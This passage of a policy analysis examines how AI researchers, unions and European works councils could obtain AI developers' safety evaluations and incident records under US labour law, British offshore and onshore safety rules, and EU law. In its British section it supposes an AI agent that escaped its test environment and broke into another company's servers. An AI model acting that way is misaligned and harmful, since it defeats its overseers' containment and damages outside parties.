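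Even if Priya's letter were protected, it would not entitle her to open a restricted folder. If the company fired her afterwards, the Board would ask whether her protected activity had contributed to the decision. The company could still win by proving that it would have fired her anyway for mishandling information. California's SB 53 holds the company to a stricter standard of proof when it dismisses a covered employee.

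Mondaq's *The NLRB Goes On A Lion Hunt* reports that the Labor Board confirmed in September 2026 that it will use the same test when employees behave abusively during protected activity, including online. This makes it easier for employers to discipline a researcher who organises colleagues in a furious social media post.

Some of the 12 might have no protection. The Act excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgement to assign, discipline or responsibly direct other employees on the employer's behalf. A team leader who decides who runs which evaluation might qualify. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court excluded a university's professors because they largely controlled its academic decisions. Most safety researchers only advise, but a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends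 whether to deploy a model, is more likely to be excluded. These exclusions may therefore make it harder for the people who know most about the evaluations to organise.

### The same request from a certified union

If a certified union made the request, the company would have to respond to it. The strength of the union's claim would vary by record.

| Record | Connection with employment | Union's likely claim |
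|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which an AI agent controlled equipment near staff | Employees' physical safety | Strong |
| Inquiry file on an employee whom the company dismissed | Discipline | Strong, though other people's names may need masking or consent |
| Measurements of how much research a model can do by itself | Job losses and workload | Fairly strong |
| Staffing and response times when monitors raise an alarm | Workload and shifts | Fairly strong |
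| Tests of whether a model could help outsiders make a weapon | Nothing specific to employees | Weak |

A dispute about technicians' productivity scores supports the claims in the second row. To challenge low scores, the union asked for parts of a supervisors' handbook, and the NLRB agreed that the union had shown that the limited sections on performance and productivity were relevant. Similarly, a union defending an engineer whom the company blamed for an incident could ask for the log entries about the incident and the rules she had supposedly broken, but probably not for the whole log.

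A union's best way to get evaluation results may be to request measurements of automated research. A union at Anthropic could ask for the evidence behind METR's finding that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration of the company's research, because that pace affects how soon models might replace union members. An employer generally has to bargain over the effects of automation on employees, even when it does not have to bargain over the decision to automate.

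The company might object that some transcripts would help attackers or reveal a model's design. Under the 1983 decision, it would still have to supply any relevant material the objection did not cover, such as the dates and causes of incidents, with identifying details removed. It would also have to bargain over the rest. *Detroit Edison* suggests a compromise in which the union chooses an expert to read the transcripts and report back. The expert could work on the company's premises, as in OpenAI's summer trial.

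A union could strengthen its claim to information through its contract. The 1983 court gave weight to the safety clauses in the chemical companies' contracts because a union needs information to check that the employer is keeping its promises. If a developer agreed to put its safety framework into a contract, the union would have a much better claim to the evaluations that show whether the developer follows it. But the developer could refuse to discuss a clause that concerned only the public's safety. Even on pay and hours, the Act requires both sides to bargain in good faith but does not require either to make a concession.

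Delay would be a serious problem. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that an employer can get a court to review a union's certification only by refusing to bargain, and that the Labor Board has declined to award damages for such refusals. A developer could therefore withhold everything until the courts ruled. Even though CenturyTel did not dispute its union's status, the judgment came more than four years after the union announced its charge in August 2021 (D.C. Circuit, 2026). After a delay that long, evaluations of a frontier model would be of little use in bargaining.

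### The Labor Board in 2026

The duty to supply information looks fairly secure for now. In August 2026 the Board gained its third Republican member, which by custom gives the majority enough votes to overturn precedent. Later that month, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) listed the precedents that Carey, the Board's chief prosecutor, wants the Board to reconsider. The duty to supply information is not among them, though she says the list is incomplete. Jackson Lewis' *Potential NLRB and Labor Law Shifts After 2026 Midterms* (2026) counts 13 areas in the memo, only one of which the Board had addressed by mid-November. The majority has until its chairman's term ends in December 2027 to overturn precedent, and a Senate under Democratic control is unlikely to confirm a successor.

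Several of the other changes would make it harder for AI staff to trigger the duty. Under *Cemex* (2023), when a union with majority support demands recognition, the employer must either recognise it or promptly seek an election. If the employer then breaks the law badly enough to spoil the vote, the Board can order it to bargain. Carey wants to end this approach. The Sixth Circuit rejected it in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, enforced the Board's order in *Cemex* the same year.

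She also wants the Board to revisit *Miller Plastic* (2023), which took a broad view of when one person's complaint counts as group action. The ruling matters to a researcher who speaks up alone in a meeting, but it matters little to 12 researchers who sign a letter together.

A third proposal, which could affect information more directly, would change the test for whether a union has given up a right to bargain. At present the waiver must be "clear and unmistakable". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026), Carey wants the Board to ask instead whether the contract covers the subject. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit used the stricter waiver rule to reject Colgate's claim that the union had given up its right to information by not asking for it during contract talks. If the Board extended the change to information requests, employers could more easily argue that a vaguely worded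 contract had already settled the union's right to information.

Unions and employees also depend on the Board to enforce the Act. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) notes that nobody can appeal the General Counsel's decision not to prosecute a charge. For about a year before January 2026, the Board had too few members to set precedent, because President Trump had removed one. States cannot easily fill such a gap. National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for July 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked a New York law under which a state agency would have handled private-sector labour disputes when the Board could not.

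### The case for organising at AI companies

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as a side project to create stronger safeguards. The Irish Times reported that she encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

Supporters of organising argue that AI researchers don't need a conventional union. Two employees can form a group, call it a union or a research council, and gain the Act's protection for acting together. The company would listen because it could not easily replace its researchers. The group could demand information about how the company divides its computing power or how fast its models are improving themselves. It could also make the company's promises more credible, because somebody inside the company would notice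 and object if management broke them.

There is good evidence that AI researchers have leverage over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI staff say they helped persuade the company to work more closely with state lawmakers, and it has recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. However, OpenAI says its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and it fired three researchers in the same week. Researchers' influence could also put them at a legal disadvantage, because a company might cite it as evidence that they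 are managers.

The supporters' legal claims are partly right. Two employees can be protected without an election, but only for activity connected with their employment, and they gain no right to information. Supporters expect most groups to avoid certification and say it adds a few extra rights, but those rights are the ones that matter for access to safety records.

Supporters are right that a company may not fire employees for a lawful strike over working conditions, though it may hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers generally keep a claim to return when jobs open. Supporters acknowledge that employees who strike purely over danger to the public may lose their protection from dismissal. They overstate how much certification would restrict a union's advocacy on wider causes. A certified union can campaign publicly about model safety, although it cannot force the company to bargain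 over it.

The Act prohibits employers from dominating or financially supporting an organisation that deals with them over working conditions. If OpenAI set up a research council, chose its members and discussed staffing with it, the arrangement could be illegal even if employees liked it. Researchers would have to create and run the council themselves. A company panel that discussed only public safety might fall outside the ban, but it would have only the access management chose to give it.

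Supporters also hope that groups at rival companies could agree to refuse work on a dangerous model design, an agreement that antitrust law might prevent executives from making. The law exempts unions that act in their own interests. But the Supreme Court held in the 1940s that a union can lose the exemption when it joins with businesses to restrain trade, so a pact that executives quietly encouraged would be risky. Each group would also need to see the other company's records, or trust somebody who had, to know whether the other side was keeping to the agreement.

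Another objection is that a union might concentrate on other issues, since its members have jobs to protect and many own shares in the company. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours unions, cites limits on surveillance and protection against job losses as examples of what unions have won so far. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises at Google's parent company, has an AI committee that wants workers to receive a fair share of any productivity gains. These aims are legitimate, but they would not necessarily lead a union to ask for a weapons evaluation.

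Both routes may be too slow. Supporters fear that AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027, which would end their leverage, and a dispute over information can continue long after that. Researchers who want access would therefore do better to use their leverage now to get a written agreement that specifies which records are open, who may read them and which outside arbitrator will rule on refusals. They could ask for this without a certified union, and the agreement could cover dangers to the public that the Act leaves out.

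## Britain: offshore safety representatives and the Google DeepMind union

In Britain, offshore oil workers elect safety representatives whether or not they have a union. Those representatives may read the document in which the operator explains why its platform is safe. Onshore, the strongest rights to safety information belong to representatives appointed by a union that the employer recognises. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI developer in London, are now trying to win union recognition.

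### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 it exploded and burned, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the most likely cause was a missing valve that the night shift did not know about. Earlier that day, maintenance workers had removed the valve from the pipework of one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. A permit recorded the work, but nobody mentioned it at the shift handover. When the other pump stopped, the night shift started the pump with the missing valve, and liquid gas leaked past the plate and ignited.

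Occidental had received earlier warnings. A rigger had died on the same platform ten months before, in an accident that exposed faults in the permit system and handovers. Cullen found that the company had not corrected them. A consultant had also told managers that a long gas fire could destroy the platform's structure, but they thought such a fire too unlikely to worry about. The men who lived on the platform might have judged the risk differently, but no rule required Occidental to show them the consultant's warning.

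Cullen published his report in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One was that every installation should have a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough to operate. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For a gas pipe, the operator might explain which valves would close after a leak, how long the living quarters would withstand a fire, and how the crew would escape in that time.

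The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation may operate, whereas an American chemical plant can operate without any official having approved its hazard analysis. The operator must then follow the safety case and review it thoroughly at least every five years.

Google DeepMind also uses the term "safety case". Its Frontier Safety Framework provides for the company to review its own safety case before it releases a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability.

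### Elected representatives on the platforms

The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989 took effect while Cullen's inquiry was still under way. They divide everyone who works on an installation into constituencies, for example by area, type of work or employer. Each constituency elects a representative by secret ballot for up to two years. Contractors, who have long made up most of the offshore workforce, can vote and stand on the same terms as the operator's staff.

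Representatives can investigate hazards and complaints, raise them with the installation's manager and speak to the regulator's inspectors. They may inspect and copy the safety documents that the operator must by law keep on board, including the safety case, but not the health records of identifiable people. The operator must consult them when it prepares or revises the safety case. If they ask, it must also give them a written summary of its main features, with details of any remedial work the operator has promised and the deadline for finishing it.

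A full safety case is long and technical, so most representatives probably rely on the summary, though they can check it against the full text. OpenAI's April 2025 framework offered employees only a summary.

### "Not required back"

Many offshore workers were afraid to use these rights. An operator could tell a contracting firm that it did not want a particular man back on the platform, a practice known as "not required back" or NRB. The operator had never employed him, so it had not dismissed him, and his own employer could say it had no other work for him.

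Cullen thought union backing could give safety representatives more credibility and help them resist pressure, but he did not recommend that unions appoint them. He recommended legal protection against victimisation, which Parliament provided in 1992. That protection covered only actions by the worker's own employer, so it did little to stop an operator from asking a contractor to send somebody else.

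Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck argued in *Paying for the Piper* (1996) that the elected system helped operators keep unions out, and that fear of losing work still discouraged people from raising dangers. They were sympathetic to the unions, but David Collinson's *Surviving the Rigs* (1999) supports their second point. Collinson interviewed North Sea workers and found that some hid accidents and near misses because they expected a report to count against them, even though managers believed they had built an open safety culture. Where workers hid incidents, the records that representatives had a right to read were incomplete.

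Offshore safety improved after 1990, but it is hard to tell how much the representatives contributed, because safety cases, a new regulator, better shut-off valves and protected refuges for the crew all arrived within a few years. The studies of fear rely mainly on interviews, which can show that people stayed silent and why, but not how many accidents their silence caused.

An AI law could copy the offshore rule that lets contractors vote for safety representatives, since AI developers also hire outside firms to test models and label data. It would need stronger protection from reprisal than the offshore rules provide. The protection should bind whichever company controls the work, because otherwise a developer could have a troublesome contractor removed without dismissing anyone.

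### Regulation 7 and its exceptions

Onshore, the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977 let a recognised union appoint safety representatives from among the employer's staff. Regulation 7 lets them inspect and copy documents that health and safety law requires the employer to keep, if these are relevant to the workplace or to the employees they represent. The employer must also give them any information it has that they need to do their job as representatives. This second right is wider because it covers information the employer has no legal duty to record.

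Health records of identifiable people are excluded from the first right. The second has these exceptions:

- **Personal information.** The employer may not have to disclose anything that relates specifically to an individual unless that person consents. A representative could learn that an engineer had turned off a monitor, but not that it was Dana Ruiz, unless Ruiz agreed.
- **Commercial injury.** The employer can withhold information that would substantially injure its business, or the business of whoever supplied it. The injury must arise for reasons other than the information's effect on health, safety or welfare at work. A developer could use this exception to protect a model's design, but not to hide a danger because staff would demand expensive safeguards.
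- **Legal proceedings.** The exception covers information that the employer obtained in order to bring, prosecute or defend a case.
- **National security.** A test that drew on classified knowledge of weapons would be an obvious example.
- **Legal prohibition.** The employer need not disclose what another law forbids it to disclose.

If a company's lawyers run an incident inquiry, the exception for legal proceedings could cover much of it, but a related case suggests a limit. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a railwayman killed in a collision asked for his employer's internal accident report. The employer had written it partly to prevent further accidents and partly to prepare for a lawsuit. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because preparing for the lawsuit was not the report's dominant purpose. The case concerned evidence in court, not Regulation 7, but a safety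 representative could use the same reasoning against a developer that calls every incident report legal work.

A representative cannot sue for information that the employer refuses to give her. She has to persuade a safety inspector to act, usually one from the local council if the workplace is an ordinary office. Breaking the regulations is a criminal offence, but an inspector may hesitate to prosecute over a missing document. Inspectors also have a duty to give employees or their representatives factual information about the premises when employees need it to stay properly informed about their safety. The American frontier AI laws place no such duty on the authorities that receive incident reports.

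Dismissing a safety representative for carrying out her role is automatically unfair. She can apply to an employment tribunal within seven days for an order that keeps her contract running until the case is decided, and the tribunal will grant it if she is likely to win. This would help a representative at an AI developer, who may not be able to go without pay until a full hearing. But the protection covers her work on workplace health and safety, and it may not cover a campaign about the harm a model could do to people outside the workplace.

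### Workplaces without a recognised union

Where no union safety representative covers a group of staff, the Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996 require the employer to consult them about matters that affect their health and safety at work. The employer may consult them directly or through representatives they elect. It must give them the information they need to take part fully and effectively, with much the same exceptions as in the 1977 regulations.

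Elected representatives can also see information from the employer's records of reportable accidents and diseases, as long as it does not identify anyone. Unlike union representatives, they have no general right to copy safety documents or inspect the workplace. If the employer chooses to consult everybody directly, there may be no representative, and each employee has to decide alone whether to question what the company says.

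### Disclosure for collective bargaining

The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 gives recognised unions a separate right to information for bargaining. A union must show that it would be impeded "to a material extent" without the information, and that good industrial relations practice would favour disclosure. This test looks harder to meet than the American test of probable or potential relevance. The duty to disclose covers only the subjects and workers for which the employer recognises the union.

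The exceptions resemble those in Regulation 7, plus one for information the employer received in confidence. The employer also does not have to show the union any document. It can instead write a letter setting out the facts, so the union depends on the letter writer's honesty.

A union that is refused information can complain to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that also decides recognition disputes. The Committee can declare that the employer should have disclosed the information. If the employer still refuses, the Committee can award better terms and conditions to the employees concerned, but it cannot force the employer to hand over the information. That may be a reasonable remedy in a pay dispute, but a union trying to find out why a safeguard failed would still lack the information it needs.

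### The campaign at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind union campaign began over military contracts. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition for both their union and Unite. Only union members voted, so the result does not show what other staff wanted.

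The two unions gave Google 10 working days to respond. On 19 May Google refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) says this opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, and WIRED reported in November that they had.

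On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the ballot was coming soon and that a simple majority of those voting would give the unions the right to negotiate for 1,200 people in London. The organisers hoped that more than half the office would take part.

TAG Alliances' *Employment and Labor Law* describes Parliament's changes, which took effect on 6 April 2026, as a way to make union recognition easier. Before then, a union that applied to the Committee had to show both that at least 10 per cent of the proposed group were members and that most of the group would probably support recognition. Applications for recognition were already rising, from 63 in 2024–25 to 76 in 2025–26, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025 26*.

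The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier joint application by the same unions for recognition at Google UK. The application had evidently not succeeded by May 2026, when LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that neither Google's UK business nor DeepMind had a recognised union.

Since 30 October 2026, another new law has let an independent union request access to a workplace even if it has no members there. An employer has 15 working days to respond and can face a penalty of up to £500,000 for breaking the rules, according to Legal 500's *A Trade Union Wants Access To Your Workforce* (2026). *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. The right of access lets a union meet and recruit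 workers, in person or online, but not read the employer's documents.

### What the staff want and how Google has responded

The DeepMind staff want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, and to restore the promise it dropped in 2025 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would not do work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini.

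The published demands do not include access to safety evaluations or incident records. One DeepMind researcher came closest, telling Nolan they hoped staff might get a seat in the ethics review, the AI review or deployment decisions, or even on the board of Google's parent company. Someone with such a seat would presumably read the papers for each meeting, but might not be free to show them to colleagues.

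The right to refuse a project would also be hard to use without some access. An engineer who objects to helping build a weapon needs to know who the customer is and what the model can do. If the company tells her only that the work is administrative, she has to take its word or refuse on suspicion. The organisers could therefore present access as part of a demand they have already made.

Google's main legal argument is about what the unions may negotiate. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that the company says bargaining covers holiday pay and hours, not which contracts and technologies staff work on. The unions have asked for recognition only on pay, hours and holidays, LBC reports, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists the same three subjects. The Committee can normally compel an employer to bargain only on these subjects, so asking for more would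 not have strengthened the application.

Google is right about what the law can force it to discuss, but it could agree to discuss more. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that collective bargaining can also cover physical working conditions, discipline and the allocation of work. An employer that recognised a union voluntarily could agree to bargain over any of these.

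Google says publicly that it values direct dialogue with employees. *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a tportal article citing the Guardian, reports that Google also told DeepMind staff by email that whether they joined a union would not affect how it treated them. The article also mentions a legal claim by a researcher of Palestinian origin, a member of the union's technology branch, who says DeepMind unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes his account.

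DeepMind staff have already won some freedom to criticise the company. Some British contracts barred employees from doing so indefinitely, even after they left. Google says that it does not enforce such terms against former employees and has removed them from new contracts, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Current employees want the terms removed from existing contracts too. Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering this, after a public campaign by Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned over military contracts. A lifelong ban on criticism could discourage a future safety representative from saying that the company had ignored a danger, even if she revealed no secrets.

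### Three documents and what a union could see

Suppose a union wins recognition to bargain over pay, hours and holidays at a London AI developer, then asks for three documents. The first is a misuse evaluation, which tests whether a new model could help an outsider make a biological weapon. The second is a report on an AI agent that escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's servers. The third is a record of harm to staff who spent months reading a model's violent and abusive output, some of whom became ill.

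| Document | 1996 rules, without a union | 1977 rules, with a recognised union | 1992 Act, recognition for pay, hours and holidays | 1992 Act, wider recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse evaluation | No | Probably not, except for dangers to the testers | No | Possibly, if the union is negotiating a right to refuse work |
| Containment failure | Only if staff were at risk | Only if staff were at risk | Perhaps facts about overtime and call-outs | Possibly, if the union is negotiating over discipline or duties |
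| Harm from disturbing content | Yes, as far as consultation requires, without personal details | Yes, without personal details unless the person consents | Facts that support a claim on hours or leave | Those facts, and more on working conditions |

Under the 1977 Regulations, a union may appoint safety representatives if the employer recognises it for bargaining on any of the usual subjects, even if only pay. The developer could therefore refuse to bargain over safety and still have to answer the union's safety representatives. For access to records, the right to appoint these representatives may be the most useful thing the DeepMind staff would gain from winning their ballot, although they have not campaigned for it.

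The harm record is the easiest of the three to obtain. A representative could ask how many people had become ill, how many hours they had spent on the material, and what the company had done to protect them. If the company has assessed the risk, as the law requires, she could copy the recorded findings. She could not see a colleague's medical notes without consent. The union could also use the 1992 Act to ask for figures on exposure, because it needs them to negotiate shorter shifts or extra leave for the testers. However, if the testers work for an outside firm, the union's representatives do not act for them, whereas on an oil platform they could have voted for the safety representatives.

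The containment report is harder to get because the agent attacked somebody else's computers. If the agent had been running laboratory machinery, the representative could ask what went wrong and how to prevent it from happening again. Here, the developer could answer that no employee was in danger. If the union were recognised for bargaining over hours, it might be entitled to know how many engineers had to work through the night, but not why the agent escaped.

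An engineer whom the company blames for the escape can also seek the records about her part in it through the disciplinary process. Lewis Silkin notes that any employee may bring a union official to a disciplinary hearing, even if the employer doesn't recognise the union. Under the Acas code on discipline, the employer should also explain the allegation in writing beforehand and normally provide copies of the written evidence. Tribunals take the code into account and can increase compensation by up to 25 per cent if an employer unreasonably ignores it. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no such written explanation or evidence.

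None of the existing routes gives safety representatives access to most of the misuse evaluation, because they act for employees and the people at risk are members of the public. British employers must, however, assess the risks that their business creates for the public as well as for staff, and record the main findings. A union could argue that if the misuse evaluation forms part of that assessment, it is a document the employer must keep, and representatives may copy such documents when they are relevant to the workplace. The developer would reply that a stranger's crime is not a risk of running its business, and that the evaluation has nothing to do with the workplace. No court seems to have decided the point for an AI model. Even if the union won, the national security exception might cover some of the results.

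A voluntary agreement would be a more reliable way to get the misuse evaluation and the containment report. The developer could agree to bargain over the allocation of work, including the right to refuse a project, and the union could then argue that it needed to know what the project's tests had found. Or the agreement could list the records that representatives may read. To be enforceable, the access clause would have to be in writing and state that it is legally binding, because British law otherwise presumes that a collective agreement is not. Lewis Silkin points out that most agreements are binding "in honour only", so if an employer breaks one, the union's last resort is industrial action.

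## European works councils: information about AI used at work

British employees get their best access to safety records only after a union wins recognition. In much of the European Union, employees can elect a works council, which represents everybody at a workplace, union members or not. Works councils matter most to people who use a frontier model but do not work for its developer, such as a nurse or warehouse worker whose employer has bought a tool built on one. A council can demand a lot of information from the employer, but the employer rarely has the developer's safety evaluations.

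### What a German works council can see

German employees can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff who are entitled to vote. The Works Constitution Act, which the German Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, requires the employer to give the council comprehensive information in time for it to do its job. The council may see any documents it needs for its duties, and the employer must provide knowledgeable staff to brief it where necessary. If the employer refuses, a labour court can order disclosure.

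The employer must also tell the council about plans to use AI in working procedures, and discuss the effects on staff early enough for objections to change the plan. Technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance needs the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024) explains that the agreement requirement covers any device capable of monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. An AI tool that shows managers what each employee types would therefore normally need the council's agreement.

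Germany amended the Act in mid-2021 to cover AI, according to JD Supra, and made it easier for councils to bring in an expert. A council normally has to show that it needs outside advice, but the law presumes the need when the council has to assess AI. The employer pays, though the two sides must agree on details such as the fee. Detroit Edison offered to show its secret aptitude tests to a psychologist of the union's choice, whereas a German council has a legal right to an AI expert. However, the expert can read only the material that the employer is able to provide.

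Section 79 of the Act forbids council members to reveal or use trade or business secrets that they learned through their position and that the employer expressly declared confidential. The duty continues after they leave the council, and it also binds their experts and union advisers. A breach can be a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, or two years if the person acted for gain or to harm somebody. This is a stronger deterrent than the damages in an American chemical worker's confidentiality agreement. In return, an employer generally can't refuse to give the council a document merely because it contains a secret. The duty covers only real secrets, so a manager could not silence the council about an embarrassing incident just by marking the file confidential. But if the secret is real, the council may learn something alarming that it can't tell the employees who elected it.

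After an accident at work in Germany, the employer must invite the works council to take part in the inquiry and give it the minutes. The council also receives a copy of the accident notification, which normally names the injured person. German law thus tends to let the council see names and rely on its discretion. But in 2019 the Federal Labour Court held that a council seeking the names of pregnant colleagues must have its own safeguards for such sensitive data.

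### What EU law adds

EU directives set minimum rights that every member state must write into national law. The 1989 framework directive on safety at work gives workers' safety representatives access to the employer's risk assessment and its list of accidents that kept somebody off work for more than three days. That list will not include a near miss, such as an AI agent almost driving a forklift into a worker. The risk assessment should still cover the possibility, because employers have to assess the equipment they choose. Employers must also consult workers about the safety consequences of new technology.

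Under the 2002 directive on information and consultation, each country chooses whether to cover companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. Employers must inform and consult representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how people work. An employer may give representatives information in confidence, which they and their experts may not pass on. In specific cases, it may withhold information if disclosure would, by objective criteria, seriously harm the business. Representatives must be able to challenge either restriction before a court or other authority.

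Multinational companies may also have a European Works Council, which deals with matters that affect staff in more than one country. Employees can seek one if the company has at least 1,000 employees in the European Economic Area, including 150 in each of two countries. A 2025 revision of the EU rules requires management to give reasons when it declares information confidential or withholds it, and confidentiality ends when those reasons no longer apply. This limit would suit AI evaluations, since a result that is sensitive before a model's release can be harmless once the developer has published it. Member states have until January 2028 to pass the necessary laws, which will apply from January 2029.

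### Article 26(7) of the AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires employers to tell the staff who will be subject to a "high-risk" AI system, and their representatives, before using it at work (European Commission, *Article 26*). High-risk systems include those intended for recruitment, decisions on promotion or dismissal, and performance monitoring. An assistant that only drafts letters would not normally count.

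The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before that date. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including most of those used in employment. For AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. For a system first put on the EU market before the relevant date, the duty applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so an employer could start using a 2026 recruitment tool in 2029 without having to give notice under Article 26(7). It is unclear whether replacing the frontier model inside such a tool would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public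 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Machinery is a larger gap. The 2026 amendment moved it to a group of products to which most of the AI Act, including Article 26, does not apply. The Estonian Trade Union Confederation's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected that this would exempt AI safety components in industrial equipment from essential requirements. The amendment partly answers the objection by ordering the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, but Article 26 is not among the provisions to be carried over. Working beside an AI-controlled machine would therefore not entitle a warehouse worker to notice, although she would be entitled to it if the same system also assigned her tasks according to how fast she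 worked.

Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers that they will be subject to an AI system, but not to give them test results. Its main value may be to prompt a council to use its other rights, which the AI Act leaves intact (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 92*).

### A request passes through three companies

Suppose a logistics company near Leipzig buys an AI agent to plan shifts and direct machines in its warehouse. The software firm selling the agent built it on an American developer's frontier model. Jana, who chairs the works council, asks her employer how the model behaved in safety tests when instructions conflicted, and whether it has caused accidents elsewhere.

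Her employer must give her the relevant documents it has, such as the instructions for use and its own risk assessment. The employer does not have the developer's evaluations, and German courts generally do not make an employer hand over documents that it neither has nor can readily produce.

The employer asks the software firm, which has more information but probably not the evaluations either. The AI Act requires the developer to document its model for firms that build on it, so that they understand the model well enough to integrate it and meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what this documentation must contain:

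- the tasks the model is meant for, the systems it can go into and the acceptable use policy
- its release date, methods of distribution and licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the types, formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- how it works with other hardware and software, and the tools needed to integrate it
- information on the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable.

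The list doesn't include safety evaluation results or incident records. Jana might learn from the information on testing data where the test examples came from, but not how often the model failed. But the list is only a minimum, and the documentation must also give the software firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The firm could argue that it needs some results for this, and the developer could reply that the Act protects its trade secrets. The list does include architecture, which METR's team inside Anthropic can't normally see, though a brief general description might satisfy the requirement.

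The evaluation results belong in a separate file. According to Better Regulation, which reproduces the Act's article on general-purpose models, the developer must keep technical documentation that includes them and provide it on request to the AI Office and national authorities. Jana's council is not one of those recipients and has no contract with the developer, so the developer has no direct obligation to it.

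| Company | What it has | What it must hand over |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Safety evaluations and incident records | Evaluation results to the authorities on request; the Annex XII documentation to the software firm |
| Software firm | The Annex XII documentation and its own tests | Instructions for use to the logistics company, if the system is high-risk and the new rules apply |
| Logistics company | Instructions, contract and its own risk assessment | Whatever the council needs for its duties, if the company has it |

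Many employers would get even less information than the software firm. If the logistics company only bought chatbot subscriptions, it would be using somebody else's system, and the developer would not owe it the Annex XII documentation. Jana and her expert could read the model's public system card, but they would have no special right to any unpublished material behind it.

The council's power over its own employer may be more useful than its right to documents. The company must assess the risks to its staff before they start working beside the agent. If it can't explain what the agent does when a sensor fails, the council can argue that the assessment is incomplete, even if the supplier has kept that information secret. The council could also refuse to agree to the system's monitoring functions until the company has a contract requiring the supplier to share relevant test results and warn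 it of incidents. A large customer might get those terms, but a small one might have to choose another product. The conciliation committee could decide that the council is asking for more than the monitoring issue justifies.

### Court cases in France and Germany

French companies with 50 or more employees must consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, before they introduce important new technology. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes a company that told its council in January 2024 that it planned to deploy new software that used AI. The company started using the software before the council had given its opinion, and the council sued.

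The company argued that it did not yet need to consult because it was still testing the tools, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025). On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre disagreed. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* explains that the judge considered the "pilot phase" a first implementation because some of the tools had been in use for several months. The court suspended the tools until the consultation closed and, according to Baker McKenzie, ordered the company to pay the council damages.

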